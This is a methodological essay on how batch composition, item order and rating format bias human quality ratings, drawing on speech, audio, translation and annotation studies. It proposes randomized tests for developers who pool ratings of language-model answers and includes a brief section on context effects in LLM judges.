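| Original, 187 systems | 304 | 304 | – | 2 | – |
| Top 50%, 93 systems | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| Top 25%, 46 systems | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| Top 12%, 23 systems | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| Top 6%, 11 systems | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

The system whose score dropped 1.28 points was an entry in the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, a regular speech synthesis competition. It ranked last in the smallest test. In the original test, no listener gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 systems, but many of those clips received a 1 once listeners heard only those 11. Scores at the top barely changed. The largest rise was 0.15 points, for recordings of a professional audiobook reader.

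Narrowing the range also made it easier to tell good systems apart. The 11 best systems form 55 pairs, and the number with a statistically significant difference rose from 2 to 25. Extra ratings can't explain the whole rise, because the 93-system test found 11 such pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original. But the statistical methods may exaggerate the rise. In the smallest test, each system's 384 ratings came from only 24 people, and the significance test that Cooper and Yamagishi used treats the ratings as independent. They also corrected for the number of comparisons. If they counted every pair in each test, a difference needed much stronger evidence to count as significant among 187 systems (17,391 pairs) than among 11.

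The rank correlation of 0.31 among the 11 best systems is weak evidence that changing the other systems in the test reverses real differences in quality, because most of the original order could have been due to chance. Only two pairs had differed significantly, and both kept their order. The range-frequency model also doesn't predict such reversals within a batch.

The change of listeners is a more serious problem for interpreting the size of the drop. Native speakers may notice faults in English speech that Japanese listeners miss. Listeners who were stricter about everything would have lowered all the scores, which didn't happen, but listeners who were stricter only about synthetic speech could produce much the same pattern. That selective strictness would also help explain why the largest drop was about one point in every test instead of growing steadily as the range narrowed.

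Comparing the new tests with each other avoids this problem, because all their listeners were native speakers of English. The 2011 entry lost 0.89 points in the 23-system test and another 0.39 when the researchers cut the set to 11 systems. The 0.39-point drop is a better estimate of how one further narrowing affects the weakest system. Chance variation in the original scores explains little of the total drop, because an average of 304 ratings with a standard deviation of about 1 has a standard error of only 0.06 points.

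Five of the top 11 systems were natural speech, although the instructions described every voice as computer-generated. Listeners therefore rated the weakest synthetic system in a set where almost half of the clips were recordings of real people. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a batch in which experts had written nearly half of the answers, which is a harder comparison than most answers are given.

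Even in the smallest test, listeners gave high scores more often than low ones, and Cooper and Yamagishi concluded that listeners keep some sense of absolute quality. The skew rules out a pure frequency principle, under which people would use every score equally often, but it is weaker evidence for an absolute standard. Raters who judge only by range will also give mostly high scores if most clips lie near the top of the test's range, as the human recordings probably did.

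### Older systems next to newer ones

Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, added strong systems instead of removing weak ones as the zoom experiment did. They chose the best representative of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and had listeners rate these systems together with four newer neural ones. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013.

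According to Cooper and Yamagishi, the three older systems kept their order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared. The reverse happened in the zoom experiment, where removing weak systems brought out differences between strong ones. Both results fit the range principle, under which a given difference in quality takes up less of the scale when the range is wide.

The two sets of ratings were collected nine years apart, and listeners in 2022 had probably heard far better synthetic voices in daily life than listeners in 2013. Some of the one-point fall may therefore come from voices the listeners remembered rather than from the four newer systems in the test. Both are context effects in the broad sense that includes remembered items. But a developer can control the batch and not the raters' memories, so it would be useful to know how much each contributed, which this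 comparison can't show.

The same researchers later ran four experiments that replicated and extended the 2013 test. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the Irish research center where two of them worked, reports that mean opinion scores were sensitive to the presence of both weaker and stronger systems.

An effect of this kind could hide years of progress. Cooper and Yamagishi point to Tacotron 2, a speech system that scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. They stress that the studies used different listeners, sentences and versions of the system, so the decline doesn't measure context effects. It does show that a score of 4.53 means little without a list of the other systems the listeners heard.

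### Tests with a fixed reference and fixed anchors

One remedy is to give every listener the same points of comparison. Audio researchers often do this with MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". Listeners can switch between several versions of one recording and rate each one from 0 to 100. One version is a hidden copy of the original, and others are *anchors*, which the researchers have degraded by a standard amount. ADAPT's summary recommends MUSHRA over mean opinion scores until something better exists.

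Fixed anchors don't prevent context effects, however. Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, degraded a 20-second jazz-rock excerpt by removing the frequencies above various cutoffs. He made two sets of 11 versions, one mostly good and the other mostly poor. Both contained the original, the same two anchors and three other shared versions, so the sets had the same best and worst versions and differed only in between. Four groups of 30 inexperienced listeners each rated one set.

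The better anchor, which contained nothing above 7 kHz, scored 27.3 points higher in the poor set than in the good one. That is equivalent to 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5, even though the anchor was supposed to keep the scale fixed. The shift was smaller towards the ends of the scale. Half of the listeners saw one slider at a time instead of a row, in case people were spacing the sliders evenly to look neat, but this didn't reduce the effect.

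Because the endpoints were the same, the range-frequency model attributes the whole shift to rank, and the result gives a rough estimate of the range weight $w$. The 7 kHz anchor was third from the bottom in the good set and fourth from the top in the poor one, so its frequency values were 0.2 and 0.7. Listeners used almost the whole 100-point scale. The model then gives

$$27.3 = 100\,(1-w)(0.7-0.2), \qquad w \approx 0.45$$

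This is close to 0.5, the usual estimate from research on squares, numerals and salaries, although these listeners judged filtered music. The calculation uses only one clip, and the screening of listeners may have affected the result. Zieliński excluded people who failed to recognize the hidden original or rated inconsistently, which removed 16 of the 60 who heard the good set but only 5 of the 60 who heard the poor one.

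Experience may reduce the effect. Zieliński cites two earlier experiments of the same kind with experienced listeners, in which the largest shifts were 22% and 17% of the scale. In one of them, changing the range instead of the ranks shifted scores by up to 13%. He treats the difference between experienced and inexperienced listeners as tentative because no study had compared them directly. A later experiment by Balyka and Zieliński, *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests* (2025), again used two skewed sets and more than 120 inexperienced listeners. They found that the mix of clips distorted the scale more than its verbal labels did.

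Zieliński reviewed about 15 years of listening tests and concluded that the methods are "inherently relative". The scores are relative, but listeners may still have standards of their own. In *How Much Is the Use of a Rating Scale by a Listener*, Schinkel-Bielefeld changed the quality of the anchor. Listeners shifted their scale by at most 60% of that change, where a full shift would mean they had no standard of their own and no shift would mean their standard was perfectly fixed. This partial shift is better evidence of a partly absolute standard than the skewed scores in the zoom experiment, because a change in the mix of clips can't produce it as easily.

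### What is known about ratings of text

Two searches of the preprint literature found no experiment that gave raters the same language-model answers in batches of different quality. One may still exist, and the searches did not cover images or video. The size of the effect and the range weight for chatbot answers are therefore unknown.

The closest evidence on how far ratings shift comes from machine translation. Raters at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) score translated sentences from 0 to 100, and the organizers have written that raters "calibrate" their use of the scale to the quality they see. In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) quotes this as one of the organizers' reasons for including every translation system in each set of 100 sentences. When raters began to see whole documents, many sets could no longer include every system.

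Knowles simulated removing the lowest-ranked system and recalculating the rankings. The order of the remaining systems changed in 18 of 25 rankings based on documents, but in only 4 of 21 based on separate sentences. These changes came from how the scores were standardized. Because the simulations reused existing ratings, they couldn't show whether the raters' judgments had shifted.

Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, came closer to testing this. To check whether raters pay attention, the WMT organizers show them some documents twice, the second time with random phrases inserted into some of the sentences. Unaltered sentences that came after at least one damaged sentence scored 1.9 points lower on average than the same sentences in the original document, across 8,924 pairs of ratings. Those that came before any damage scored 0.26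 points higher, across 2,378 pairs.

Contrast would have raised the scores after a damaged sentence, so this result points towards assimilation. The effect is tiny, equivalent to less than 0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But the sentences belonged to the same document, and raters were asked to judge each one in context. A correct sentence may really be a worse translation when the one before it is nonsense. Answers to separate prompts don't depend on each other in this way. Knowles and Lo write that it "remains an open question" whether raters shift their scores when they meet a new distribution of quality.

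*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports an anecdote that suggests a contrast effect. One person rating how subjective texts were noticed giving lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. The texts were not model outputs, and one rater's impression can't establish how common or how large the effect is.

The speech results give reason to expect some shift in ratings of text, because in both cases people usually judge one item at a time, on a short scale with vague labels, without seeing the whole batch in advance. But the shift could be larger or smaller for text. A listener in the zoom experiment heard about 180 short clips and soon had a good idea of the range. Someone who reads long answers may get through only a few dozen in a day, and may forget the first ones by the end. An answer can also contain an error, such as a false date, that is wrong regardless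 of the other answers in the batch, while the naturalness of a voice has no such outside check.

Raters must also notice that a batch is good or bad before it can influence them. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites work in which only English teachers or trained evaluators could tell human writing from the output of models of that time. If raters can't see that the answers in a strong batch are better, the batch should affect their scores less. For text, expert raters might therefore show larger context effects than crowdworkers, although Zieliński's comparison suggests the opposite for audio.

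### A randomized test on one's own data

A developer can measure the effect directly with a design like Zieliński's. Suppose the developer takes ten answers of middling quality, the *targets*, and builds two batches of 50 around them. Both batches contain the targets, the same terrible answer and the same excellent one, but the other 38 answers, the *fillers*, differ. In the weak batch, 30 fillers are worse than all the targets and 8 are better. The strong batch reverses those numbers.

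The fillers in both batches should cover similar topics and have similar lengths, so that only their quality differs. The developer also needs to know which fillers are better than the targets without relying on ratings from the batches. Other raters could, for example, compare fillers and targets in pairs.

Random assignment in the same week is the most important part of the design. The developer should also draw all the raters from one pool and give them the same guidelines. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, found that the choice of raters and changes in their behavior over time both add variation that the usual confidence intervals miss.

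Raters should see several fillers before the first target, because the batch can affect their ratings only after they have seen some of it. The targets should appear at the same positions in both batches. Nobody should rate both batches, because the first would become part of the context for the second.

The developer averages each rater's scores for the ten targets, then compares these averages between the two groups. Averaging first matters because ten ratings from one generous person aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. Alternatively, the developer can use clustered standard errors, which allow for the similarity of one person's ratings. *MOS vs. AB* (Finkelstein and Clark, 2023) uses them to study the reliability of speech tests.

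If $D$ is the targets' average rating in the weak batch minus their average in the strong one, the range weight follows from

$$\hat w = 1-\frac{D}{S\,(F_{\text{weak}}-F_{\text{strong}})}$$

where $S$ is the gap between the average ratings of the shared best and worst answers, and each $F$ is the targets' average frequency value in that batch. In the weak batch, the targets hold ranks 32 to 41 from the bottom, so $F_{\text{weak}}=35.5/49=0.72$. In the strong batch they hold ranks 10 to 19, and $F_{\text{strong}}=13.5/49=0.28$. If raters give the worst answer a 1 and the best a 5, then $S=4$, and a range weight of 0.5 predicts a shift of 0.90 points. A measured shift of only 0.3 points would put $w$ at about 0.83.

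This estimate describes the raters' behavior in that task, not a fixed trait. Raters who remember many answers from earlier projects will shift less when the batch changes, so their estimated $w$ will be higher. If $D$ is negative, the estimate is above 1, which the range-frequency model doesn't allow. A clearly negative $D$ would therefore be a sign of assimilation.

The test as described measures only the effect of rank. To measure the effect of range too, the developer can add a third group whose batch matches the strong batch, except that a mediocre answer replaces the terrible one. Batches B and C differ in the same way. A developer who only wants to know whether two existing datasets are safe to merge can skip the special fillers and place the targets among typical answers from each dataset. The difference in the targets' ratings measures the total shift, but estimating $w$ from it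 would also require the targets' range values.

### How many ratings the test needs

The number of ratings depends on the smallest shift worth finding. Suppose that this is 0.3 points and that the ratings of a target have a standard deviation of 1. For an 80% chance of detecting such a shift at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent ratings in each batch is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.85\times 1^2}{0.3^2}\approx 175$$

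where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the shift. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. Halving the shift to 0.15 quadruples the requirement to about 700. A shift of 0.9 points, which equal weights for range and rank would produce in the example, would need only about 20.

Few developers will recruit 175 people per batch and use one target rating from each. If each rater scores $m$ targets and any two of those scores have a correlation of $\rho$, each batch needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many ratings. With ten targets and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many, or about 330 target ratings per batch.

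| Targets per rater | Target ratings needed per batch | Raters needed per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 175 |
| 5 | 245 | 49 |
| 10 | about 330 | 34 |
| 20 | about 505 | 26 |

Adding targets reduces the number of raters needed, but only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.1, the test needs at least 18 raters per batch however many targets it uses, because scoring more answers doesn't remove differences in leniency between the two groups. The correlation is worth estimating from earlier data, since with ten targets, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the requirement from 34 raters per batch to 65. Using more targets also gives a better idea of how answers shift in general, since any ten may happen to be unusually easy or hard to shift.

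A test of this size can also give a useful negative result. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.21 points on either side of the measured shift, or about 0.12 on either side of $w$ in the example. If the measured shift is 0.05 points, the interval runs from -0.16 to 0.26, which rules out a shift of 0.3 between these batches. A nonsignificant result from a test with five raters per batch rules out very little.

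The developer should fix the rules for excluding raters before looking at the scores and report how many raters each rule removes from each batch. Otherwise the exclusions can undo the random assignment. Weak and strong batches aren't equally hard to rate, as Zieliński's uneven exclusions show, and a rule that removes careless raters from one batch may leave equally careless ones in the other.

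## Ordering the items within a session

A rating can also depend on when an item comes up. Suppose two raters score the same batch in different orders. The rater who sees the eczema answer just after a dangerously wrong answer gives it a 4, while the rater who sees it just after an excellent one gives it a 3. This is *sequential contrast*, a shift in the score away from the item or items just before. In *sequential assimilation*, the score shifts towards them, so the rater who had just seen the wrong answer would give the lower score.

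Both effects show up as a correlation between successive ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for it with a regression:

$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1 y_{t-1}+\beta_2 g_t+\text{noise}$$

Here $y_t$ is a rater's score for the current item, $y_{t-1}$ is the same rater's previous score, and $g_t$ is the current item's quality according to experts or the average of many raters. If raters judge each item on its own, $\beta_1$ is zero. Contrast makes it negative and assimilation makes it positive, but other effects can produce the same signs. A rater who expects good and bad items to alternate may hesitate to give a third 4 in a row, which looks like contrast. A slow drift in a rater's standards looks like assimilation, because neighboring scores share the drift.

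*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) separates the previous item's influence from that of the whole set. It covers 29,466 interviews for a German study grant, where each evaluator saw 12 candidates, and 8,423 at a consulting company, where each saw three. The order was close to random, and other evaluators' ratings gave an independent measure of each candidate's quality. Candidates got lower ratings when the others in the sequence were better, and the candidate just before had about three times the influence of the average other candidate. After a "yes" vote, the next candidate was about 15% less likely to get a "yes" for the grant and 40% less likely at the company. If these influences are additive, the other ten grant candidates together had about three times as much influence as the previous one.

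### Order effects in ratings of text

Mathur and colleagues reanalyzed existing datasets and found that the direction of the effect depended on the task. In two true-or-false tasks, raters who usually agreed with experts tended to alternate between labels. The odds of a "true" label were about 16% lower after another "true" in one task and 43% lower in the other. Reliable raters showed no clear effect when rating the emotions in news headlines, perhaps because six other ratings came between one rating of anger and the next.

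Their fourth dataset is the closest to absolute ratings of chatbot answers. Crowdworkers scored machine translations on a 100-point slider, in sets of 100 sentences, with at least 15 workers per set. Here the researchers found assimilation. A previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03 standard deviations among reliable workers and by 0.19 among workers whom quality checks had rejected.

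Sentences that followed a low-scoring sentence averaged 0.18 standard deviations lower than those that followed a high-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because all of them saw the sentences in the same order. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, that is 0.12 points, compared with about a full point in the speech and audio experiments that changed the whole set. Even 0.12 may be too high, because the comparison doesn't adjust for the quality of the sentences that came next, and a coefficient of 0.03 implies a gap of only about 0.07.

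Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, describes a contrast effect in hate speech ratings, in which raters labeled tweets as less hateful when the preceding tweet was more hateful. Because order effects go in opposite directions in different tasks, a correction estimated on one kind of text can't safely be applied to another.

Scores can also drift over a session regardless of what came just before. For *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 908 people label 3,000 tweets in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to get a "hate speech" label, and 4.5 points less likely to get an "offensive" one. The researchers suggest that fatigue or boredom caused the drop, but they couldn't test this.

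The reported significance levels overstate the evidence for this drift. The roughly 15 raters of each tweet all saw it at the same position, so a few especially hateful tweets near the start could produce the same slope. The reported standard errors match a calculation that treats all 44,550 labels as independent. If differences between tweets explain 40% of the variation in labels, the standard errors should be about 2.6 times as large, and only the result for offensive language stays significant.

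*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* gives more detail on the rater who noticed a contrast effect. Three people scored 1,000 texts from 0 to 100, in batches of 250 and in random order. Four months later, two of them rescored 250 of the texts. Neither remembered their earlier scores, and the new ones correlated with the old at only 0.58 and 0.42. One of the two suggested order as a possible reason, since they may have begun to look for signs of objectivity after several subjective texts. But the original raters had sharply disagreed on 220 of the 250 texts, which would lower the correlations anyway. The texts also formed a new batch, so the set had changed along with the order.

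### A fresh random order for each rater

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every rater a separate random order. Suppose each extra point of quality in the previous item lowers the next score by 0.1 points, and quality within the batch has a standard deviation of one point. If three raters share one order, the resulting shift in an item's average score has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and adding more raters with the same order doesn't reduce it. With three separate orders, the standard deviation falls to about 0.06 points and keeps falling as raters are added.

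Shuffling a batch doesn't change its distribution of quality or how each item ranks within it, so the batch effect remains. Part of the sequential effect also remains, because answers in a strong batch usually follow other strong answers. If one batch is a point better than another on average, contrast with the previous item still lowers the better batch's scores by about 0.1 points.

Random order is already common practice. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people rate model responses in a new random order each session, with about a week between sessions that used different scales for the same items. Developers should also save the order each rater saw. They can then run the regression on their own data, preferably replacing the rater's own score for the previous item with other raters' average for it, so that a drift in one person's standards isn't mistaken for assimilation.

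### Previews and practice items

Early in a session, raters don't yet know how good or bad the items will get. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) argue in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* that people therefore avoid the ends of the scale at first. On a five-point scale, someone who gives the second item a 5 has no higher score left for a better one. Random order spreads this caution evenly over the items, but the caution still pulls the averages of the best and worst items towards the middle.

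A preview of the range can prevent this. In *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations* (Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach, 2015), 57 handball coaches graded 20 videos of young players in random order. Some coaches first watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test. Coaches without the preview gave the best or worst possible grade only 7 times in their first 280 grades and 17 times in the next 280. With the preview, the counts were 26 and 23. These counts are small, and grading players on a dribbling course is very different from grading written explanations.

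For pooled ratings, the preview examples should come from the whole project and stay the same for every batch. Previewing each batch's own best and worst answers would help raters stretch the scale to fit that batch, making scores from different batches harder to compare. A shared preview could reduce differences caused by the range, because remembered items count as part of the range. It can't remove the effect of rank, which shifted the scores of Zieliński's shared anchor even though both sets had the same best and worst clips.

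Practice items let raters settle into the task before their scores count. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler tested them in 17 experiments with 1,640 people, who rated the sentiment of customer reviews from 1 to 5. The first few items had a contrast effect: opening with very positive reviews lowered later scores, and opening with very negative ones raised them.

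Three well-chosen practice reviews reduced the average error on the next 15 reviews from 0.58 to 0.47 points, while three random ones reduced it only to 0.54. Error was the distance from the average score that a large group had given the same reviews. The well-chosen sets began with a review that wasn't extreme, followed by a very negative one and then one near the middle of the scale. The researchers derived this order from food reviews, but it also worked for hotel reviews. The experiments don't show whether practice would also make scores from two different batches agree.

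### Session length and breaks

The evidence on session length is mixed. In the translation data, the previous score's influence on reliable workers fell from 0.044 in the first third of the 100 sentences to 0.015 in the last third. The previous candidate's influence on interviewers also weakened during a sequence, but experience from earlier sequences didn't reduce it. If raters have to readjust at the start of each session, fewer and longer sessions are better. But fatigue, the suspected cause of the drift in the hate-speech labels, is a reason to keep sessions short.

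None of these studies compared sessions of different lengths, so a developer has to use the project's own data to find the limit on session length. If each rater sees the items in a separate random order, the same item will come early for some raters and late for others. A growing gap between its early and late scores is a reason to shorten the sessions.

Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the previous candidate mattered less after a longer break, and more when the two candidates had the same gender or field of study. A rating queue could therefore include pauses and keep answers to the same prompt apart. Warning people seems to do little, since the effect remained after the grant program told its evaluators about it.

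### Sorted queues

Order effects do the most damage when an item's position in the session is linked to its quality. This happens when a team rates one model version after another, sends items to raters topic by topic, or starts with the items that a classifier scores as most harmful. Beck raises the same concern about active learning, in which a model selects the items whose labels would improve it most.

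In a queue sorted by quality, the previous item is close in quality to the current one and has little effect by itself, but the whole run of earlier items can bias the rating. In the extreme case, a rater compares each answer only with those seen so far in the session. That rater would give every new answer a 5 if the queue ran from worst to best, because each would be the best yet, and a 1 if it ran from best to worst. Real shifts should be much smaller, but they go in the same direction for every rater given the same order, so averaging across raters can't remove them.

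Drift over the session adds to the problem. If a queue runs from the most harmful items to the mildest and raters become less inclined to apply a "harmful" label as they work, the difference between the top and bottom of the queue will look too large. The falling share of harmful items may also change what raters count as harmful.

The simplest remedy is to let the classifier choose which items people rate but not their order. Answers from different model versions should be shuffled together within each session. If urgent cases have to come first, other raters can score a random sample of the queue in shuffled order, and the gap between their scores and the original ones shows how much the sorting affects the ratings. Topics that need different specialists can't be mixed this way, so each remains a separate batch with its own scale.

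### Language models as raters

A language model that judges many items in one conversation has a context too, because the earlier items and its verdicts on them are part of its input. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested 12 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or a comment was appropriate. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers, with "yes" making up 90%, 50% or 10% of the answers. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common verdict differed from the one it gave without a history. The effect was about twice as large for items on which a model gave inconsistent verdicts, and five earlier answers shifted verdicts about as much as fifty.

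The study's figures suggest that the overall shift was towards "yes", although Temkit describes it as towards "no". The bias score measures the change in the probability of the history's dominant answer. After mostly "no" histories it averaged -0.113, meaning that "no" became 11 percentage points less likely. In a separate measurement on code review, GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of answering "yes" also rose from 13% after both "yes" and "no" histories. The experiments therefore show that earlier messages can change a model's verdicts, but the direction of the change remains in doubt.

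Temkit also reports drift when models judged items sorted from clearly good to clearly bad, with "no" verdicts rising from 7% to 100%. That order would have raised the share of "no" verdicts even without drift. Shuffling is still a sensible precaution when several items must go in one conversation.

Unlike a human rater, a model can be reset before each item by starting a fresh conversation. This takes more compute, but it completely removes the influence of earlier items. It also removes the batch effect, because the model's context contains no other items.

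Even when every item has its own conversation, the rest of the prompt still affects the scores. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), mentioning favorable feedback from readers or an earlier judge raised the scores in every configuration. Changing the score format shifted the level of the ratings but largely preserved their order. A developer who edits the instructions or the scoring format halfway through a project may therefore end up with scores on two different scales.

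## Choosing the rating format

Shuffling spreads out order effects but doesn't change how strong the batch is overall. A developer who wants to limit the batch's influence can change the rating task. Raters can use a longer or shorter scale, follow a written description of each level, score two responses together, or choose between responses without scoring them. Context affects the judgment at a different point in each format, and each format loses some information that another keeps.

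### The number of categories

In *The Category Effect with Rating Scales*, Parducci and Wedell (1986) had people rate the sizes of squares on scales of different lengths. Some people saw mostly small squares and others mostly large ones. Relative to the length of the scale, the two groups' ratings differed more than twice as much with three categories as with nine. The difference was smaller still with 20 or 100 points.

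A longer scale may not work as a remedy for text, because Parducci and Wedell's explanation of why it helped with squares relies on repeated items. They skewed their sets by showing some squares more often than others, and they proposed that people remember only about 12 recent items and give every copy of a repeated item the same category.

Suppose 4 of the 12 remembered squares are copies of the smallest one, and a rater tries to use every category equally often. With three categories, the four copies fill the lowest one, and the next square up goes in the middle category, halfway up the scale. With nine categories, equal use would spread the copies over the lowest three, but a rater who gives identical squares the same rating puts them all in category 1. The next square can then go in category 2, only an eighth of the way up. The repeated small squares therefore raise the ratings of the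 others much less on the longer scale.

When Parducci and Wedell skewed the spacing of the squares instead of their frequencies, lengthening the scale did not weaken the effect of the skew. Every square appeared equally often, but more of the different squares were near one end of the range. The effect persisted on longer scales because raters could spread these squares over as many categories as the scale offered.

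Chatbot answers rarely repeat word for word, so a batch of them is more like the sets with skewed spacing. A longer scale therefore probably won't stop the other answers in the batch from affecting each rating. In Zieliński's listening test, the shared anchor's rating moved by more than a quarter of the 100-point scale. Stock refusals may be an exception. If 15 of 50 answers are the same refusal, raters will probably give them all the same score, and a long scale should reduce their effect on the other ratings.

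Very long scales don't add much precision. *The effect of number of rating scale categories on levels of interrater reliability*, a computer simulation of clinical ratings, found that reliability rose steadily up to seven points and hardly at all beyond that, even at 100. Very short scales leave many ties. Five to seven levels is a sensible length for most projects because of its precision, not because it protects ratings from context effects.

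### Written level descriptions

The HelpSteer2 guidelines combine words of degree with criteria raters can check. For helpfulness, raters must distinguish "extremely helpful" from "mostly helpful" and "partially helpful". Context can affect where they draw those lines.

The descriptions for correctness are firmer. A 3 requires that the response "contains no misleading information or hallucinations", so a false claim about steroid cream should keep the eczema answer below 3 in any batch. But a 3 allows "a small amount of missing information", and raters may judge what counts as small by how complete the other answers were. Raters also tick boxes for faults such as incorrect information, missing key information, repetitions and contradictions.

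How raters apply the description of a score can depend on their experience, even when the description sounds absolute. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people scored answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7. The guidelines reserved a 7 for an answer so good that "you cannot think of a way to make it better". Raters gave many answers a 7, and about 80% of the answers scored above 4. Raters' ability to think of improvements depends partly on the answers they have seen, so raters used to a stronger model might have given far fewer 7s.

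Some evidence suggests that category words have a meaning of their own. In the experiments reported in *Category Scales*, people responded to the words themselves as well as to their number and order. The spacing between two words could also stay the same when other words on the list changed. But these results don't show that people apply a label to the same items when the batch changes. In Mellers and Birnbaum's exam experiment, ratings shifted despite the verbal labels, and in Balyka and Zieliński's experiment, the mix of clips mattered more than the labels.

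Those labels were much vaguer than a paragraph of guidelines. A proper test would vary both the descriptions and the batch, but none seems to exist for language-model answers. Wang and colleagues provide a looser comparison, since they based the HelpSteer2 guidelines mainly on those of HelpSteer, an earlier dataset whose responses were a third as long and came from an older model.

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
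|---|---|---|
| Average length of a response, in characters | 497 | 1,493 |
| Average verbosity score (0 to 4) | 1.53 | 2.00 |
| Average helpfulness score (0 to 4) | 2.79 | 2.87 |

Measured in the earlier dataset's standard deviations, length rose by 2.3 but the verbosity score rose by only 0.5. Helpfulness scores barely changed, although stronger models wrote most of the newer responses. This pattern could arise if raters judged each answer against the rest of its dataset. However, the prompts also changed, from business tasks with long documents to conversations that the team had selected partly for complexity. That could produce the same pattern, since a long answer to a complex question isn't necessarily wordy. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so the test is still needed.

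The randomized design with a weak and a strong batch can be extended to test whether the full descriptions help. Half of the raters in each batch would get bare numbers and the other half the descriptions. If the descriptions help, ratings of the target answers will shift less between batches for the raters who have them. Detecting a 0.3-point reduction in the shift takes about twice as many ratings per group as detecting a 0.3-point shift, because the reduction is a difference between two differences. With ten targets per rater and the same assumptions as before, each of the four groups needs about 67 raters.

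Some developers go further and replace the levels with yes-or-no questions. Lian and colleagues, for example, had raters pass or fail videos on set criteria such as physical plausibility. They cite agreement of about 89% for a checklist in another video dataset, and chance-corrected agreement below 0.1 in one trial of a multi-level video scale.

Context can shift all the raters' pass marks together, so they may agree closely even when the pass mark has moved. If raters in the earlier example pass everything that seems to belong in the top half of the scale, the item with a quality of 6 passes in batch A and fails in batch B. With equal weights for range and rank, it stands 72% of the way up the scale in A and 38% in B. Context is much less likely to change judgments on a criterion such as "the person in the video has three arms" than on "the video looks natural".

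The tick boxes also make it easy to check existing data. A developer can compare the average correctness score of answers with no faults ticked across batches. If these answers average 3.8 in one batch and 3.3 in another, the raters are probably using the numbers differently. The check can miss a shift that also affects the ticks, because raters must use judgment to decide whether a fault such as "key information is missing" applies.

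### Scoring two responses together

HelpSteer2's raters scored two responses to the same prompt one after the other. According to Wang and colleagues, this gives better-calibrated scores, because a rater who finds one response much better than the other can make sure the scores reflect the difference. It also discourages careless work and makes quality checks easier. The team chose two responses per prompt, rather than the four used for HelpSteer, to reduce the mental load on raters.

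Each response then becomes part of the context for rating the other. If a rater has 12 items in mind, including the one being scored, replacing a worse partner with a better one lowers the item's rank by one place. Its frequency value falls by 1/11, and if range and frequency have equal weights, its rating falls by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The true effect is probably larger, because the partner is the freshest item in memory and answers the same question. If the rater considered only the pair, the better response would get a 5 and the worse one a 1, however small the difference.

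This contrast does little harm, and may even help, if the developer only needs to know which response is better, but it is a problem when a model learns the scores themselves. The two responses in each HelpSteer2 pair always came from different sources, so the oldest model's answers were usually paired with answers from a newer source. Contrast within pairs would then lower the oldest model's scores and exaggerate the gap between generations.

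Bansal and colleagues had people score both responses in a pair from 1 to 7 and compared the results with scores from people who saw one response at a time. For 58% of 500 pairs, the two methods disagreed about which response was better or whether they were equal. That figure needs a baseline, since two rounds of single ratings would also disagree on many pairs. A cleaner test would show every rater the same response, paired at random with either a weaker or a stronger one. The difference between the response's average scores in the two groups would measure the partner's influence.

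### Choosing between responses

With pairwise choice, raters don't need to agree on what a 3 means. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares pairwise choice with ratings by having the same people use both formats on the same items. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings in each of three categories. Each expert scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and coloration. The experts also compared half of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category.

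The experts agreed more closely when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement among them, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

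The comparisons used 45,900 judgments and the ratings only 3,750, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal. Some of that advantage may come from finer resolution, because a five-level scale leaves many of the 50 paintings tied, while a large number of comparisons can separate them.

Kendall's W also can't show whether comparisons are less affected by context. It depends only on the order of the paintings, and in the range-frequency model context doesn't change the order within a batch.

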